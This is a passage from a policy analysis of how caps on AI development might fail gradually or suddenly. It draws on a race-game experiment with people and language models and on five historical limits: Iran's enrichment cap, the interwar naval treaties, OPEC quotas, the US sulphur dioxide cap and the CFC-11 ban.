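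In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more that round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 if the opponent plays safe and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if the opponent plays unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, but may lose everything. The chance of losing everything is the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe.

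A mathematical model in which successful strategies spread through a population predicts a sharp drop in unsafe development at the highest level of risk. Players in the model choose unsafe development 99.2 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98.0 percent at the middle one and 1.9 percent at the highest. Domingos and Han did not find this pattern in people, whose behavior showed no clear difference between the 60 and 90 percent risk conditions.

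One possible reason is that people differ. Pham and colleagues grouped the first five rounds of 340 human records and 420 records from seven language models into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the people, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. A population of people with different breaking points would respond gradually even if each person changed abruptly, just as the ten varied laboratories do when the expected penalty is fixed.

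But people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of whether they would. They also took more risks when they were behind. These reactions could help one breach spread to other players.

People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The language models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5's rate was 33 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's was closest to the human rate, at 54 percent. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, unlike the research shares in Gan's main model.

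The language models' choices may reveal little about strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. In another test, retelling the game as a different story changed the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points. Pham and colleagues did not run the full set of tests on the seven models they compared with people, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

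Even the human results are weak evidence about AI companies. The players had no shareholders, staff or governments to answer to, and they knew the exact formula for the risk. The experiment had no cap to break and nobody to enforce one. Only the winner could suffer a disaster, whereas a catastrophe from AI could harm everyone. The experiment mainly gives a reason to doubt that real decision-makers would all change course at the exact point a theory predicts.

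### Which caps would fail gradually and which suddenly

A cap is likely to fail gradually if the actors under it stand to gain different amounts from breaking it and each violator's chance of punishment doesn't depend on how many others there are. American chip export controls meet the first condition fairly well, because many smugglers and buyers decide separately, with different profits at stake. Hundreds of thousands of chips have gotten through, but the controls still seem to limit what China can buy. Enforcement is limited, though, so a large enough rise in smuggling could reduce each smuggler's chance of punishment and make the controls fail faster.

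A treaty between the United States and China would be much more likely to fail suddenly. Each country would comply mainly because the other did, and with only two main members, the loss of either would end the agreement. A country with a secret project would also appear compliant in official records until somebody found the project, and by then its rival might be unable to catch up. Company promises have a similar weakness if each company agrees to slow down only if every rival does, because one refusal releases them all.

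Better training methods gradually weaken a fixed compute cap, but the consequences could still arrive suddenly, once developers can train a dangerous capability without exceeding the legal limit.

Some causes of sudden failure are easier to change than others. Governments cannot make the United States and China indifferent to each other's behavior, but they can make punishment automatic, so that many violations at once do not overwhelm the inspectors. They can also agree in advance on limited responses to small breaches instead of threatening to abandon the whole agreement. Faster disclosure of internal progress would give a hidden lead less time to grow.

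If a cap fails gradually, the number of known violations is a useful measure of how well it is holding. But if the cap could collapse suddenly, that number may stay at zero until it does, so enforcers would learn more by assessing what a violator could gain, how many breaches they could punish at once, and whether each member still expects the others to comply.

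## What limits in other fields show about the manner of failure

No government has openly capped training compute, so nobody has yet seen such a cap fail. Limits in other fields have longer records. This section compares five numerical limits that somebody had a reason to exceed: Iran's uranium enrichment limit, the tonnage limits on warships between the world wars, oil production quotas, the American cap on sulphur dioxide, and the worldwide ban on producing CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam.

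### Iran's enrichment limit

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. In July 2015 Iran promised six world powers that it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, and they agreed to lift sanctions in return. IAEA inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily, and their instruments measured the enrichment level while the plants ran.

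President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the enrichment limit for another 14 months, then broke it openly. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reports that Iran told inspectors on 7 July 2019 that its main plant would enrich uranium up to 5 percent. The next day Iran reported a level of about 4.5 percent, and instruments confirmed that it was above the 3.67 percent limit. The South China Morning Post's *Iran has breached uranium enrichment cap, United Nations nuclear watchdog confirms* reports that Iran announced the breach hours before the inspectors did and called it a response to the American withdrawal.

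The dates and levels in the table come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The last column is calculated with the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| From | Highest enrichment level | Share of the work needed to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 3.67% (the limit) | about 64% |
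| 8 July 2019 | 5% | about 71% |
| 4 January 2021 | 20% | about 90% |
| 17 April 2021 | 60% | about 98% |

Uranium enriched only to the limit had already received more than half the enrichment work that a weapon needs. A second safeguard therefore limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep, and Iran exceeded that limit a week before it exceeded the limit on enrichment.

Monitoring outlasted the limit by more than a year and a half. In January 2020 Iran dropped all operational restrictions but said it would keep cooperating with inspectors. In February 2021 it stopped giving them the recordings from their own equipment and ended their daily access on request. The IAEA had warned that it might never recover the lost knowledge. In April 2021 Iran took its largest step, enriching uranium to 60 percent.

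The Iran nuclear agreement had a severe penalty, but it took effect only if a participant complained to the UN Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The United States tried this in 2020, but most of the council replied that it had given up its right to complain by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025 to complain, so the sanctions returned more than six years after Iran's first breach.

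### Tonnage limits on warships

The Washington Naval Treaty ended a race to build battleships after the First World War. It limited total battleship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Cruisers and other smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but a navy could build as many as it liked.

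Each government had to tell the others the weight and dimensions of its new battleships and aircraft carriers, but not of the cruisers it built for its own navy. The treaty provides for no inspections or penalties.

The main limits held for over a decade, partly because governments at first gave up little by accepting them. Costlow (2022), an analyst skeptical of arms control, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts governments had already chosen for financial reasons. Japan's navy minister said privately that he had no chance of building the fleet he had planned and wanted to scrap the plan. His admirals considered 70 percent of American tonnage essential but accepted 60 percent because they knew Japan would lose an unrestricted arms race.

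The cheating was modest. Italy's four Zara-class cruisers, finished in 1931 and 1932, weighed between 11,326 and 11,712 tons, 13 to 17 percent over the limit. Circumvention affected the balance of power more than cheating did. According to Costlow, Japan built heavy cruisers that were faster and better armed than American ones and meant them as substitutes for battleships. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the pause in battleship building a fiction, since the competition had moved to cruisers and submarines. That seems too strong, because the governments did scrap and cancel ships, and a cruiser could not fully replace a battleship.

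Inside Japan, opposition to the naval limits grew while the government still complied with them. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace a struggle between the Navy Ministry, which supported the limits, and officers of the Naval General Staff, who opposed them. The struggle was most intense in the early 1930s, over a second treaty, signed in London, that extended the limits to smaller ships.

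Japan formally renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one country ended the limits for all five, but no earlier than the end of 1936. In 1935, while the limits still applied, France started a battleship that took it past its allowance for new ones. It defended this by pointing out that Britain had just made a separate naval deal with Germany. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

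The two years' notice gave the others time to respond, but they were slow to use it. Costlow cites historians who blame American and British leaders for trying to save the limits after the politics behind them had changed. Congress had also been reluctant to pay for ships that might be scrapped under a later treaty, so the US Navy was below even its permitted strength.

### Oil production quotas

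OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries, has set production quotas for its members since 1982. A member earns more by pumping above its quota as long as the others hold back enough to support the price. OPEC cannot fine its members, and it has relied on them to report their own production, which they have reason to understate.

Colgan's 2014 study, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, used American government estimates instead. From 1982 to 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96 percent of the time. Its nine main members pumped on average 10 percent more than they were allowed, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day. Iran had the best record and still exceeded its quota in 72 percent of months. Saudi Arabia did so in 82 percent of months, and Algeria in every month.

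The quotas had little effect even as rough guides, since changes in them explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month changes in production. Colgan also found that OPEC members used up their reserves at about the same rate as other oil producers, after allowing for factors such as reserves per person and investment risk. He concludes that OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those". Some economists, however, credit OPEC with real influence, and Colgan mentions an estimate, for a different period, that puts average overproduction at only 4 percent.

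A limit that barely restrains anyone can survive a lot of cheating, because nobody loses much from the cheating. Colgan thinks OPEC lasts for political reasons. For example, membership is associated with more foreign ambassadors in a country's capital, which suggests that it brings prestige. So an organization's survival is poor evidence that its limits work.

Ibrahim found that from 2000 to 2012, OPEC members cheated mainly when they had spare production capacity. This is relevant to the worry that chips will pile up during a pause in AI training, because idle capacity makes a breach quick and cheap.

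Cooperation broke down suddenly in March 2020 because of a dispute over production cuts, not accumulated cheating. OPEC wanted deeper cuts as the pandemic reduced demand, but Russia, which had coordinated its output with OPEC for three years, refused. Saudi Arabia then cut its prices and announced that it would pump more, and on 9 March the price of crude oil fell by about a quarter. Five weeks later the same countries agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of world supply. They could restore the limits so quickly because the price war was costing all of them money and because a country can turn its wells down again.

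### Sulphur dioxide from power plants

In 1990 Congress capped American power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the plants had emitted in 1980. The program began with the dirtiest plants in 1995 and covered nearly all large ones from 2000. A plant must hold one allowance for every ton it emits, and owners can buy, sell and save allowances.

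Instruments in the smokestacks measure emissions continuously. When one breaks down, the rules require a deliberately high estimate in place of the missing readings, so an owner gains nothing from a faulty instrument. For each ton emitted without an allowance, the owner owes $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and loses an allowance from the following year. The fine is due without any demand from the government, so no official has to decide whether to punish a powerful company.

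Compliance with the US cap on sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants has been close to 100 percent. Emissions fell below the final cap in 2007, three years before it took full effect. The program was also lucky, because cheaper rail transport let many plants switch to low-sulphur coal from the western states at little cost. The price of an allowance directly measures the pressure to cheat, and in most years it was far lower than Congress had expected.

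### The ban on CFC-11

CFC-11 destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, required all countries to stop producing it for almost all uses by 2010. Countries report their own production, and from 2006 on they reported close to zero. The treaty's procedure for handling breaches relies more on technical help and diplomatic pressure than on punishment.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported evidence of cheating in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, using atmospheric measurements from remote stations around the world. They expected the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere to fall faster and faster as old foam released the last of its gas. Instead it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then only about half as fast.

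The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres also grew by 50 percent, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, peaks in CFC-11 began to coincide with peaks in other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen from 54,000 tons by 13,000, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could account for only up to half of the rise. Leaks from old buildings and accidental production also seemed unlikely causes, so they concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

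The breach of the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11 was small compared with the cuts the treaty had achieved, since emissions of the chemical had peaked at about 350,000 tons a year in the late 1980s. It still slowed the decline of ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about a fifth. Later studies traced roughly half of the increase in emissions to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheap. Chinese authorities then shut down illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

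### The five limits side by side

| | Iran | Warships | Oil quotas | Sulphur dioxide | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3.67% enrichment | 35,000 tons a battleship, 10,000 a cruiser, with national totals for battleships | a quota for each member | 8.95 million tons a year | almost no production from 2010 |
| Monitoring | inspectors and instruments on site | governments' own reports | members' reports and outside estimates | instruments in every smokestack | governments' reports and independent air measurements |
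| Penalty | return of sanctions, if somebody triggers it | none | none, apart from occasional price wars | automatic fine and a lost allowance | mostly diplomatic pressure |
| Pressure | sanctions returned although Iran had complied | military rivalry and resentment of the ratio | revenue from extra barrels | price of an allowance, usually low | cheaper foam |
| Path | kept, then broken in announced steps over 21 months | mostly kept for over a decade, then ended by one notice | exceeded almost constantly, with rare sudden breakdowns | almost always kept | kept, quietly broken for several years, then largely restored |

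### Cheating as a warning of withdrawal

The naval treaty is the only one of these cases in which quiet cheating came before open withdrawal, and it doesn't fit that pattern very well. Italy cheated on cruisers, but Japan withdrew, and Japan's complaint was about its inferior ratio rather than Italy's ships. These cases therefore give enforcers little reason to treat small violations as an early warning of withdrawal.

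Iran twice went slightly over a separate limit on heavy water in 2016, but it sent the excess abroad. It later broke the enrichment limit openly, announcing that it was doing so. OPEC members have cheated for decades, but most have stayed. The Chinese foam makers cheated, then complied again. The sulphur dioxide program had hardly any cheating, so it offers little evidence about how limits fail.

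Political developments gave better warning. Iran's government said in May 2019 that it would stop observing parts of the agreement, two months before it exceeded the enrichment limit. Japanese officers had fought the naval limits for years before their government renounced them. An inspector who counted only violations would have missed both signals. This suggests that those monitoring an AI agreement should follow what military staffs, legislatures and company boards say about the cap as closely as they follow activity in data centers.

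Cheating may be an alternative to withdrawal. A party that can cheat without being caught has less reason to leave, because it gets the extra oil or the cheaper foam and keeps the benefits of membership. Iran could not have secretly enriched uranium to 60 percent at a monitored plant. Good monitoring may therefore turn some secret violations into open withdrawals, which is still better for the other parties because they know who has left.

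### Automatic and severe penalties

The sulphur dioxide program has both the only fully automatic penalty of the five and the best record, which seems to support the idea that certainty matters more than severity. But its penalty was also severe compared with the gain from cheating. A plant that emitted one ton too many saved the price of an allowance. If caught, it paid the fine and gave up an allowance. Cheating therefore didn't pay as long as

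chance of being caught > allowance price / (allowance price + fine)

With allowances at $150 and a fine of $2,000, a 7 percent chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating. At the peak in late 2005, when an allowance cost about $1,600 and inflation had raised the fine to about $3,000, the chance needed was still only 35 percent. The monitoring instruments made the actual chance close to 100 percent. The program would probably have worked with much weaker monitoring or a much smaller fine, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

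Iran's case supports a narrower point, that a penalty deters only to the extent that compliance avoids it. The United States reimposed severe sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept its limits. If sanctions cost a country $10 billion when it breaks a limit and $8 billion when it keeps it, breaking the limit costs only $2 billion more, even though the sanctions are harsh. The threatened UN sanctions still depended on Iran's conduct, but they would follow automatically only after a government complained, and for years the governments with a clear right to complain preferred to negotiate.

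Price wars are severe, but they punish everyone who sells oil, including members who kept to their quotas and the country that starts the war. So no member can threaten one over every small excess, which is partly why small excesses are so common.

None of the five cases had a mild penalty that applied automatically, or a severe one that officials imposed reliably at their own discretion, so the claim about automatic penalties remains plausible but untested. The one automatic system is also domestic, which matters because a plant owner in Ohio cannot withdraw from the Clean Air Act, whereas the United States and China could each refuse to pay a fine under a treaty, even if the treaty imposed it automatically.

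### Major and minor parties

The naval treaty gives the clearest comparison between a minor party's cheating and a major party's withdrawal. Italy's four heavy cruisers together exceeded their limits by between 5,300 and 6,900 tons. After Japan withdrew and the limits ended, its battleship Yamato alone exceeded the old maximum by more than 25,000 tons, and every other navy was free to build too. Japan's share of the permitted battleship tonnage was less than a fifth, but the other navies could not safely stay under a limit that Japan had left.

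The Iranian agreement supports the same conclusion. The United States had accepted no limit on its own enrichment, but its withdrawal removed most of Iran's reason for keeping to the cap. A party can therefore be essential to a cap because of what it provides, such as sanctions relief, markets or chips, even if the cap does not restrict it.

The illegal production of CFC-11 took place largely in China, a major country, which complicates the claim. The damage stayed small because the Chinese government had not withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol and could close the plants. Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer, exceeded its quota in most months for nearly three decades without ending the quota system. So even a major party's cheating can do less harm than its withdrawal, and the government's willingness to repair a breach may matter more than the size of the country.

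This claim has the most support of the three. The chip export controls also fit it, since Washington approved more chips for China than smugglers had probably brought in, though none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026. But major parties do not withdraw at random. Japan left after years of growing rivalry, and some of the damage that followed would probably have happened even if Japan had stayed until the treaty was next due for revision.

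### How far the comparison reaches AI compute

Five cases are too few to show how often limits fail in a particular way, and these five are not a random sample, since all are famous and well documented. Undiscovered cheating is missing, which probably makes open failure look more common than it is. The cases also differ in many ways at once, including the number of parties, the quality of monitoring and the difficulty of the limit, so nobody can isolate the effect of one feature. High compliance may just mean that a limit required little, as the naval limits did at first.

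AI compute differs from all five because the amount needed to do harm keeps falling. A ton of sulphur dioxide does about as much damage today as it did in 1990, and physics determines the work needed to enrich uranium to 90 percent. Warships did improve, and the naval treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. That would be too slow for compute. At an efficiency gain of threefold a year, developers would need over 6,000 times less compute for the same ability after eight years, and at sixfold about 1.7 million times less. An AI cap needs a faster way to change its number than any of these limits had, and these cases offer little evidence about whether parties would accept constant tightening.

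A single breach of an AI limit could also bring a far larger gain than breaches in these other fields did. A country that pumps 10 percent too much oil earns somewhat more money, and a few overweight cruisers are not enough to win a war. In most of these cases the harm grew roughly in proportion to the excess, so the other parties could tolerate some cheating while they decided how to respond. If one secret training run could produce a decisive advantage, that tolerance would be dangerous, and the finding that minor cheating does little damage would not apply.

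The limit on Iran's nuclear program is the closest match to a limit on AI, because a nuclear weapon is also a large gain reached through small steps. Inspectors confirmed Iran's breach within a day, while its uranium was still well short of weapons grade. A compute cap set far below the dangerous level could provide a similar warning, but only if inspectors could see the chips. Iran enriched uranium at a few known plants, whereas the hidden sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten have no monitoring instruments.

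AI training also has no equivalent of the atmosphere, which mixes everyone's emissions and lets scientists on a Hawaiian mountain detect those from a factory they have never heard of. Even with that advantage, it took more than five years to discover the CFC-11 emissions and about another year to bring them back down. The ozone layer can withstand a delay that long, but in Gan's example of a joint pause on AI, the leader would have at most a year to respond.

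A broken limit on AI would also be harder to restore. The oil producers could cut their output within weeks, and China could stop the extra emissions by closing a foam plant. But as Barnett points out, a government that had trained a forbidden model could not prove that it had deleted the model.
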